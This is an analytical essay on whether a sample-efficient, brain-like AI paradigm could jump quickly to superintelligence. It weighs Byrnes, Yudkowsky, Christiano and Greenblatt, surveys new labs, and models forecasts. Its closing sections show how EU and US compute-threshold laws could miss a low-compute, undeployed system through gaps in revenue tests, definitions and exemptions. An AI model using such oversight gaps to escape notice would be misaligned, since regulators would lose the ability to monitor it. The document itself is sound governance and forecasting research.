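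So a big jump on Atari would not have refuted Christiano, nor does the lack of one refute Yudkowsky. Even on Christiano's account, large jumps are possible if the last step towards general AI happens in a field with as few researchers as this one had. Yudkowsky said his view allowed for this possibility, since few people might have worked on the decisive method since a prototype two years earlier.

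He compared people with cheetahs to explain why investors might miss such a line of research. For most of history, human intelligence did not make anyone faster than a cheetah. An investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs until people had accumulated enough intelligence to build cars, and by then the contest would have been nearly over. In the same way, investors might fund profitable specialised AI while the research leading to general intelligence had still produced little that could be sold.

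Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out the most important use of early AI, which is speeding up research, especially AI research. He argued that even a mediocre general system would be extremely valuable for this, and he expected it to attract huge investment years before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Natural selection could not use early humans to design better cheetahs. His reply is convincing if a mediocre version of the new method can do useful research, but the cheetah comparison works better if the method is useless until it is nearly finished, as Byrnes believes.

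They also disagreed about business history. Yudkowsky said that small software teams had often beaten large corporations between 1980 and 2000, which he could not reconcile with Christiano's model. Christiano answered that large groups can raise more money and hire more people. He also estimated that a year of software progress is worth about a doubling of hardware, so a group with better ideas would still need a lot of chips to compete. He still thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could build something significantly better than Google Translate, but he claimed that such upsets become rarer and milder as the stakes rise.

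Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, raised a problem with this. DeepMind wanted to build general AI and seemed to think sample efficiency was important for doing so, so its lack of effort in that area suggested that even a rich laboratory could neglect something important to its own goal. Christiano thought it about equally likely that DeepMind shared his low opinion of the Atari test, which he considered mostly a test of how fast an agent learns to see. This explains why DeepMind might neglect the benchmark, but not why it would neglect sample efficiency in general.

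It is also hard to decide where a field begins and ends. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of gradual progress could say that the winning technique had been a small field of its own. Christiano avoids this problem by making a claim about timing. He thinks a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important area people notice it and invest heavily before it takes the lead, so outsiders can see it catching up. He allows an exception for private projects that put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, though he thought these were becoming rarer. He also gave a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to something like Yudkowsky's abrupt scenario.

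### Discoveries that came late

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, so one might expect somebody to have found a much better learning algorithm by now if one exists. But he gives some examples of such breakthroughs: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

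The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence about AI because nobody had spent billions of dollars trying to improve either one. They show only that people overlook ideas in neglected fields, which Christiano accepts. Bitcoin is a better case because it led to a very large market, but that market took years to grow.

The nuclear chain reaction is the example closest to AI in its stakes. Byrnes himself raises the objection that nobody could have produced one before the necessary physics existed, and answers that some missing piece of understanding may be holding back the next AI paradigm in the same way. That is possible, but it makes the chain reaction an example of a difficult problem rather than a neglected one. The breakthrough was sudden, but its importance was not lost on everyone outside one small group. Within months of the discovery of nuclear fission by chemists in Berlin at the end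 of 1938, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might be possible.

Byrnes's other comparisons also concern difficulty. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a fairly simple framework. These cases show that a short answer can take a long time to find, even when able people are looking for it. Byrnes says decades of work and billions of dollars have already gone into understanding how the cortex learns, which would mean that the problem itself is hardly neglected.

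He expects people to neglect partial progress. A new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. LLMs can already do a great deal, and as they improve, a promising rival could look unimportant for longer. He compares the new paradigm's likely status shortly before the breakthrough to that of probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as programs. Probabilistic programming has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most AI researchers ignore it.

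Readers of the post objected that early versions of the new method would probably be useful when combined with LLMs and would therefore attract money. One argued that somebody with a large cluster would use the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Another pointed out that evolution builds brains through small changes, each of which must help the animal, so the brain's algorithm should be of some use before it is complete. A third replied that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but engineers copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece.

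Byrnes doubts that partial versions would add much to LLMs. He thinks the cortex contains the essential algorithm and that AI researchers already know about the other useful components. But this assumes that researchers will get little from a partial understanding of the cortex, which is the point in dispute. The evolutionary argument is some evidence against him, though one innovation could still have supplied most of the benefit.

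Another commenter doubted that there is anything dramatic left to find. Several recent alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. This is reasonable evidence about text predictors but weaker evidence about agents that learn in some other way, since researchers built these alternatives for much the same task as the transformer.

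The falling cost of computation is another reason a breakthrough might come soon after decades of failure. One commenter estimated in 2025 that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Small groups could then afford many experiments at that scale. However, the estimates in the previous section leave the computation in a human lifetime uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

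### Who is searching now

Several well-funded companies are now looking for new learning algorithms. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, comes closest to the subject of premise 1. Its founders are the brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, who used to work at the brain-implant company Neuralink. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the founders believe people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. They are considering new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

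Flapping Airplanes first raised $180 million. In October 2026 it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation to train AI with less data and compute, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. It has no product and only a couple of dozen staff, according to Rojas (2026) in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*. The venture firm GV, one of its investors, calls it an "anti-consensus bet" in *Better Wings*, but adds that backers of the established AI laboratories are funding it too.

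David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest first round ever in Europe. It has since recruited six senior colleagues, four of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver wants agents to learn by trial and error in simulated environments instead of from human writing. The company is renting Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs from Google, so it is not looking for a learner that needs little computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

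Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, the general-AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, and left because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's models* reports that Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. An agent that learned this way would not need the replay that makes EfficientZero so compute-intensive to train, and it would satisfy premise 2 if it were also capable enough and learned fast enough.

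Less is public about Oak Lab's funding or staff. On an episode of the venture firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. He and Javed argued that the world is far too complex for people to simulate well, and that agents should learn their own models of it from experience. Silver's plan relies on simulated environments, so even researchers who agree that LLMs are insufficient are pursuing quite different ideas.

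Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. Early in 2026 he was reportedly trying to raise $500 million to $1 billion. He said this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The same article describes Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as another attempt to find approaches beyond LLMs.

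None of these companies is known to have demonstrated a general learner that needs far less data than an LLM. Their funding shows what investors think is possible, and investors may be wrong.

Current funding supports Christiano's prediction that people would bet heavily on such a method before it worked. He also said that language modelling in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Chip sales that year were about $550 billion, so if he meant annual revenue, his estimate implies between $55 million and $550 million for language modelling. Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised nearly $2.3 billion. The comparison is rough because they will spend the money over several years and on different ideas, but investors are clearly no longer ignoring the search for new learning algorithms.

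The same facts still give Byrnes and Yudkowsky some support. Tworek's complaint suggests that a company can dominate AI and still neglect the research that might replace its products. A well-funded team can also be small. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of work, which two dozen people could do in about 15 months. Even if investors know who is on such a team, outsiders may not know how far it has got.

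Byrnes worries most about researchers who test new ideas on toy models and publish the results. If one of them found the missing algorithm, the funded companies could copy it as soon as they recognised its importance. Like the EfficientZero team, a solitary inventor would probably soon have competitors, but whether they could catch up would depend on how much work remained after the first convincing result.

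## How fast capabilities would rise, and what forecasts leave out

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence, and that this would happen within about two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress with LLMs takes millions of person-years of research.

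He starts counting when the new method does something that LLMs can't and that looks like a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Until then, he expects most people to consider the method irrelevant. At the low end of his range, a single training run passes both points, perhaps within the same week.

This requires fast training. Byrnes expects training to take a system from random starting values to adult human ability in a couple of weeks, on about ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs). He assumes the system would learn at least 100 times faster than a person, partly because many copies could pool their experience. But learning 100 times faster would compress twenty years into about ten weeks, and compressing them into two weeks would require learning about 500 times faster. If the brain's computation is at his upper limit, ten H100s running at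 40 per cent of their peak would need about six months. The two-week figure therefore relies on part of the extra factor of 100 that he did not justify.

### Why Byrnes expects a short climb

Byrnes's main reason is that LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text and the new paradigm would not. Imitation makes a system useful early, because it can reproduce what people already know, but he thinks such a system becomes hard to improve much beyond that. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand might ask what it means, while an LLM trained on the remark becomes more likely to repeat it. Byrnes also points to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language without a grammatical language to learn from. He doesn't think an LLM trained without any grammatical text would ever produce grammar.

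An AI that doesn't learn by imitation has to work almost everything out for itself. It can't compete with LLMs until it can use language and do serious intellectual work, and Byrnes says that every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also stop it from reaching that point. After that, he thinks developers could easily improve it by making it larger, faster or more curious, or by running many copies that share what they learn.

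His analogy is AlphaZero, which started with random moves and no human games. DeepMind had to do a lot of work to build a program that could reach a skilled player's level this way, but very little more to make it far better than any human.

A superintelligence, as he uses the word, need not already know everything. If its training included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about it. But it could spend a day reading and experimenting, which at its speed would be months or years of thinking, and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

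Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a slower rise to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the brain's method in outline.

He relates this to a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

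rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Ten times the effort on a problem ten times as hard leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. Forecasters who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think improvement will get harder, but that AI systems will do enough research to more than make up for it. Byrnes expects a fast rise even if the effort stays the same, because he thinks improvement will be easy.

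### Two candidates for the bottleneck

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to the challenge in the comments by proposing compute efficiency. An early version of the new method might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, and he expects researchers to take a while to bring this down to the brain's level. Until then, progress would depend on how fast developers could add chips.

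This meets Byrnes's conditions, because such a system could do impressive work while needing too much compute to improve quickly. If a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, the middle estimate given earlier, the first expert-level system would take 10^27, about 50 times the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Only organisations with very large data centres could train it. However, Greenblatt concedes that developers could expand quickly at first by using the data centres they had already built for LLMs. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a small group with little hardware could make the breakthrough than against the claim that capabilities would rise fast.

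Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method must be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they still took many years of research.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations, each of which is hard to find and makes an AI somewhat smarter. Researchers might build an early AGI after finding a few of them, but need much more work to find the rest. The early system might be extremely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes had considered whether there might be 10,000 separate obstacles and rejected the idea because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Twenty is harder to reject, since a brain design with 20 important parts would still be fairly simple and would easily fit in the genome. The same commenter had earlier argued more generally that evolution must have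 built the brain from individually useful innovations, and Byrnes had replied that a system missing any essential part would not impress anyone. That may be true, but researchers could still have difficult innovations left to find once they have all the essential parts.

Even if the commenter is right about the amount of work, capabilities could rise quickly. If 5,000 researchers switched to the new method after its first success, they would put in the 30 person-years Byrnes estimates in about two days, and 10,000 person-years in two years. Research doesn't divide that neatly, but the work could take 3,000 person-years, 100 times his estimate, and still be finished within his two years. A team of two dozen people working alone would need 125 years to do that much. His low estimate therefore matters most for whether a small group could finish before others joined in.

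### How long AlphaZero's climb took

Greenblatt also disputed the analogy with AlphaZero. Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and the earlier ones got fairly close to the best players using imitation and human rules of thumb. Byrnes answered that LLMs correspond to those earlier programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that LLMs would then automate a large part of human work first, before the new paradigm overtook people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

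He estimated the climb in standard deviations of skill among Go players. By his reading of a published graph, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose between hours 15 and 40 of one training run from the level of about the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. This was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, or more than 4 for each tenfold increase. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, so he settled on 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

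He put a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, which leaves a gap of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* standard deviations, crossing the gap takes

extra compute = 10^(5.5 / s)

This comes to 24 times as much compute if *s* is 4 and 560 times if *s* is 2. Greenblatt gives a rounder range of 30 to 300. But he expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute when it reaches the level of top humans, and at that rate the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much. He also thinks the returns could rise to between 4 and 6, in which case AI would pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

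Go is also unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. The program has the exact rules, can play millions of games without risk, and gets a clear result from every game. An AI that ran a company or did biology would get slower and less certain feedback. So AlphaZero shows that a learner can pass human level without imitating people, but it is poor evidence about how quickly this would happen elsewhere.

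### Adding imitation to the new paradigm

Developers might also make the rise more gradual by combining the new method with imitation. Greenblatt thinks even a brain-like system would do better after 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data, and that companies would train it this way to get a useful product sooner.

Byrnes replied that a module that made Alice repeat whatever Bob says would hinder her learning. He said she benefits from being able to predict what Bob would say, but that predicting Bob is different from imitating him. Greenblatt answered that it doesn't matter whether this is called imitation if data from humans helps the system pass gradually through the range of human ability.

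Greenblatt is more convincing about how companies would behave, since they would sell a hybrid whether or not it resembled a brain. Byrnes can still reply that a hybrid that relies on imitation would be no better than an LLM. He starts counting person-years only when the new paradigm does something LLMs can't, so his claim becomes easier to satisfy as LLMs improve and the starting point moves closer to superintelligence. If LLMs could already do most scientific work, a short step from there to superintelligence would be much less surprising than a short step from today's toy models.

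Greenblatt mainly expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, but he gives about a 3 per cent chance to a version of the basement scenario in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He puts the chance of a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research, and at 20 per cent at some point before vastly superhuman AI.

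### The route through automated research

LLMs might also find the missing algorithm if they first automated AI research and sped up their own improvement, as in Forethought's plan. In Bostrom's formula, capabilities would then rise quickly because of greater optimisation power.

Forethought dates the start of this process to when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Together they might make about ten times as much progress as the humans alone, because their strengths differ. At that point the AI systems would probably still be much less sample-efficient than people, but would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge.

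This weakness leads to what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. LLMs understand the transformer well because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. When automated researchers invent a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough to teach the next model. Automated researchers could therefore match people at using existing techniques but fall behind at using the ones they invent. They could write a lot of varied training material about each new technique, but this would take time and compute. If they avoided unfamiliar techniques to save that effort, they would miss some of the best ideas.

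Improving training data causes another delay. Companies currently do this by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result.

Forethought expects both problems to slow the process but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by roughly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each step still takes half as long as the one before, but the whole series takes 36 months instead of 24. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time needed.

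The calculation works only if progress would have accelerated anyway. Forethought admits that a compute shortage might prevent this, since many algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs and chip supply would grow slowly during such a rapid process. Researchers describe the feedback with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* appeared to be 1.6 but half of past progress had depended on growing compute, the true value would be 0.8 and progress would slow down. This is a serious problem for the whole route because Gundlach and colleagues, in the work described earlier, found that most of the efficiency gain they could explain depended on scale.

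If the process did accelerate, Forethought thinks the resulting learner would probably be at least as sample-efficient as a person, though perhaps through better in-context learning or synthetic data rather than a new way of training from scratch. It would still have to learn most jobs, but if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, it would have more than 300 years of experience to study. It could probably also learn work unlike the tasks on which AI researchers had developed it, just as the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

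Patel is less sure that the first step would work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and that it isn't clear sample efficiency in training has improved much. His evidence is that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy a secret training method that way. This evidence is suggestive, though methods also spread when researchers change jobs and publish papers.

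Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He asks whether systems without human-level sample efficiency can do the research needed to achieve it, and leaves the question open. Forethought is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of LLM training has improved. Patel and Forethought differ mainly in how much they expect from AI researchers that are fast and numerous but need many examples to learn.

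Byrnes doubts that LLMs will find the new paradigm on their own, and expects them to help only as earlier research software did. He adds that his argument would change little if LLMs found it themselves, because it is about what happens after the discovery. It would matter to governments, though, because the discovery would then come from a large data centre after a period of visibly faster research.

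### What a sudden gain does to a forecast

Forecasters who extrapolate from compute usually work with effective compute, which is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If physical compute grows *c* times a year and efficiency grows *a* times, then after *t* years

effective compute = starting value × (c × a)^t

They then estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires and project when that much will be available. This assumes that efficiency improves smoothly and that the relation between effective compute and ability stays the same.

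Suppose compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times, so that effective compute grows 15 times. A sudden efficiency gain of size G is then worth

years of progress = log G / log(c × a)

A 1,000-fold gain would make an ability arrive 3 / 1.176, or about 2.55, years sooner. If the gain came in January 2029, an ability that the trend had placed in January 2032 would arrive in about June 2029.

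| Sudden gain | Years of progress at 15 times a year | At 20 times a year | At 3 times a year (compute stops growing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 400 times | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.6 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 million times | 5.1 | 4.6 | 12.6 |

The 20-fold column matches Greenblatt's estimate that two years of progress multiplies effective compute by perhaps 400. The same gain equals more years of progress when the ordinary trend is slow, so a breakthrough would disrupt forecasts most if the growth of data centres had stalled.

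The 2.55-year figure also applies only if whoever makes the discovery has as much compute as the leading companies. Suppose a small group has ten GPUs and a leading company has 100,000. A 1,000-fold gain would give the group a tenth of the company's effective compute, which would put it about ten months behind. The group would overtake the company only if the gain were more than 10,000-fold, or if the new method could do things that the old one can't do at any scale. The company could adopt the method once it heard about it, and would then be 2.55 years ahead of its own schedule.

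The multiplier also has to be the same at every scale. If it was estimated from small experiments, it might be much larger or smaller in a full training run, as the history of the transformer suggests. If Byrnes is right that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, no multiplier exists, because no amount of LLM training would give the same result. Forecasts that count the breakthrough as extra effective compute therefore can't represent his view.

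A forecast might also already include some of the gain. A 1,000-fold breakthrough once every twenty years is equivalent, in the long run, to an improvement of about 1.4 times a year. If the historical trend in algorithms includes such breakthroughs, a forecaster could get the average pace right and still be wrong by years about when an ability arrives.

The effect of 2.55 years of progress depends on the returns to effective compute. At Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, a 1,000-fold gain would raise a system by 3.6 standard deviations, from the level of an average person to roughly that of the best person in 6,000. That is a huge change but not superintelligence. At 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the same gain would raise it by 12, to a level far beyond any human. Premise 4 therefore requires both a sudden gain in efficiency and much higher returns than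 there have been for LLMs.

### Warning signs

The usual measures of AI progress would give little warning of a new paradigm. Tracking training compute would give none if the decisive runs used ten GPUs. Capability indices, such as Epoch AI's, combine many benchmark scores into a single number for each model, and people watch the highest number. A new kind of system wouldn't change that number until it beat the best LLM.

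The same is true of time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models reached about 12 hours in early 2026. A brain-like learner with a horizon of two minutes would go unnoticed by this measure, even if it had reached two minutes after a single day of training. On Byrnes's account, by the time such a learner set a new record, superintelligence would be at most two years away.

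A better indicator would be how fast a system learns when it starts with no human text. Researchers could record how much experience and compute it needs to reach a fixed level on tasks new to it, and whether the next version needs much less. Robotics might also provide a sign, since Byrnes allows that an early version of the new paradigm could be profitable there. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours. An AI that learned to control a series of unfamiliar robots within hours each would be more worrying than one that set another record on a coding test.

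Such measures would also produce false alarms. EfficientZero looked like such a warning in 2021, but five years of work since have brought only modest gains on the same games. The measures would also work only while researchers published their results or let outsiders test their systems.

If Greenblatt is right, there would be more obvious signs. Early versions of the new method would improve LLMs or attract large investments, and the usual measures would start to rise faster. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued partly about an economic version of this. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within one year. Byrnes expects nothing like that before superintelligence.

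### What would count against Byrnes

In 2026, after studying where the efficiency gains in LLMs had come from, Byrnes wrote that he stood by his original post. In July he argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that even if RL used half of an LLM's training compute, it might supply only about 0.01 per cent of the information that the model learned. A reader objected that a little information about how to reason could matter far more than a lot of trivia, and Byrnes largely agreed. But he maintained that RL had not built a large new body of knowledge in LLMs, whereas it had in AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours.

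He applied the same standard to the mathematical results that LLMs had begun to produce. Mathematicians could quickly understand these results using concepts they already knew or could learn from textbooks. A real counterexample would be more like the new concepts developed over the two centuries between early and modern number theory.

LLM progress in 2026 has still weakened part of his case. Early in the year he conceded that LLMs were doing more than he would have guessed. In June he withdrew his prediction that they would "plateau", saying they might keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, without ever acquiring certain other abilities. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 also counts somewhat against him, though those games are small and closed.

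It is hard to say how much all this should matter, because Byrnes admits that he finds it difficult to make concrete predictions about LLMs based on the ability he has in mind, a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods. He does make one such prediction, that LLMs will never found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human intervention. An LLM that did so would be strong evidence against him. But few people could do it either, so LLMs could fail at this for years without showing that he is right.

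Whether an LLM can keep learning over time is a more practical test. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that LLMs can't acquire this ability by imitation. He expects that an LLM that kept training on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and eventually get worse. A commenter on the post cited recent progress, particularly Doc-to-LoRA, Sakana AI's method for quickly updating an LLM's weights from a document. This is weak evidence against him, because absorbing a document is much easier than building up a new field of knowledge. It would be much stronger evidence if an LLM worked in an unfamiliar field for a year, retained what it learned and kept improving without new human data.

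Success by LLMs would mainly show that no new paradigm is needed, not how fast a new paradigm's capabilities would rise if somebody found one. Greenblatt thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence about speed, because people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted it better. He treats it as evidence of about 2 to 1 in their favour, which would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90 per cent to 82.

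The most direct evidence against premise 4 would be a brain-like system that did valuable work LLMs couldn't do and then took many years and thousands of person-years to get much better. Nobody has built such a system. In 2025 Byrnes expected the new paradigm to arrive in 5 to 25 years, so its absence in 2026 isn't evidence against his view.

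## What rules tied to computing power would miss

Premise 5 is that governance that depends on large, visible amounts of compute would fail against a learner that needs little. The European Union and three American states have put compute thresholds into law, so we can work out which duties a training run that uses little compute would trigger.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators would presumably rather regulate AI systems by what they can do. But nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, and tests of a finished system can miss some of them. Training compute is a rough substitute that a developer can calculate in advance. According to a recital of the EU's AI Act, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, so developers should know before they finish that they will cross the compute threshold. California's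 SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review criteria, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Large amounts of compute are also expensive and hard to hide. At the GPU speed and rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, and finishing it in 90 days takes about 32,000 GPUs. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, including their servers, the GPUs would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town. A run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400, and one GPU can finish it in a month. An inspector could expect to find an installation of 32,000 GPUs but not a single GPU.

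California's legislators also wrote in their findings that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This makes sense if the most dangerous systems are also the most expensive, which Byrnes denies.

### The triggers in current law

The EU's AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video (summarised in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 2025). The provider must then keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are usually exempt from the first two duties,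 according to the articles reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk. The provider must also test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Neither level depends on the provider's revenue.

The American laws set a higher threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and RL. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are large frontier developers and have more duties. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures, according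 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Of the three laws, only SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

New York's original law counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's output if the compute for them cost more than $5 million (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Its new definition of a frontier model also leaves out training on another model's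 output, which legislators had recognized as one way a cheap model could become dangerous.

### Three training runs and two firms

Suppose a small firm, with less than $500 million in revenue, and a large one each train three general-purpose language models and offer them in the EU and all three states. By 2028, when the last of the Illinois duties begins, the firms would face these rules.

| Training run | Either firm in the EU | Small firm in the three states | Large firm in the three states |
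|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Normally nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10^24 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Nothing | Nothing |
| Just over 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Transparency report on release, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a published safety framework and, in Illinois, yearly audits |

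Even a large company that already publishes a safety framework for its other models doesn't have to include the two smaller runs, because the framework only has to cover frontier models.

Revenue matters for the largest run, but it is a poor guide to what a developer can afford. Flapping Airplanes has raised over a billion dollars and has no product. At the assumed price, it could pay for seven or eight runs of 10^26 FLOP and still count as small. California would require it to publish a report when it released a model, but not to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

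A small firm might not release its model. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that developers of the new paradigm will probably never deploy it before it reaches superintelligence, because they would need little compute and so have little reason to seek revenue, and because any engineer preparing a release could be improving the system instead. SB 53 requires a transparency report only before or when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. It also requires large frontier developers, but not small ones, to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A small firm that kept its system to itself would have to report a critical safety incident only if its training run had passed 10^26 operations.

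The state laws may not cover a very sample-efficient agent, because they apply only to foundation models. Part of the definition, which also appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, is that the developer trained the model "on a broad data set". This describes an LLM well, but it is less clear whether it describes an agent that started with random values and learned from its own experience in a simulator. A court might well decide that varied experience is a broad data set, but a developer could argue otherwise. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, an exemption that would cover some of the toy-model researchers who worry Byrnes most.

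Somebody might also apply a new learning method to an existing model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This rule is sensible as long as large changes in ability require a lot of compute. A method that let an open model learn lasting skills from a few examples could change its abilities greatly with much less.

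European law can reach systems trained with little computing power. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that a model below 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. So a superintelligence trained on one graphics card would be within the Act's definitions if its developer offered it in Europe. But the Commission or its scientists would have to notice the model before designating it, whereas compute thresholds make developers identify themselves.

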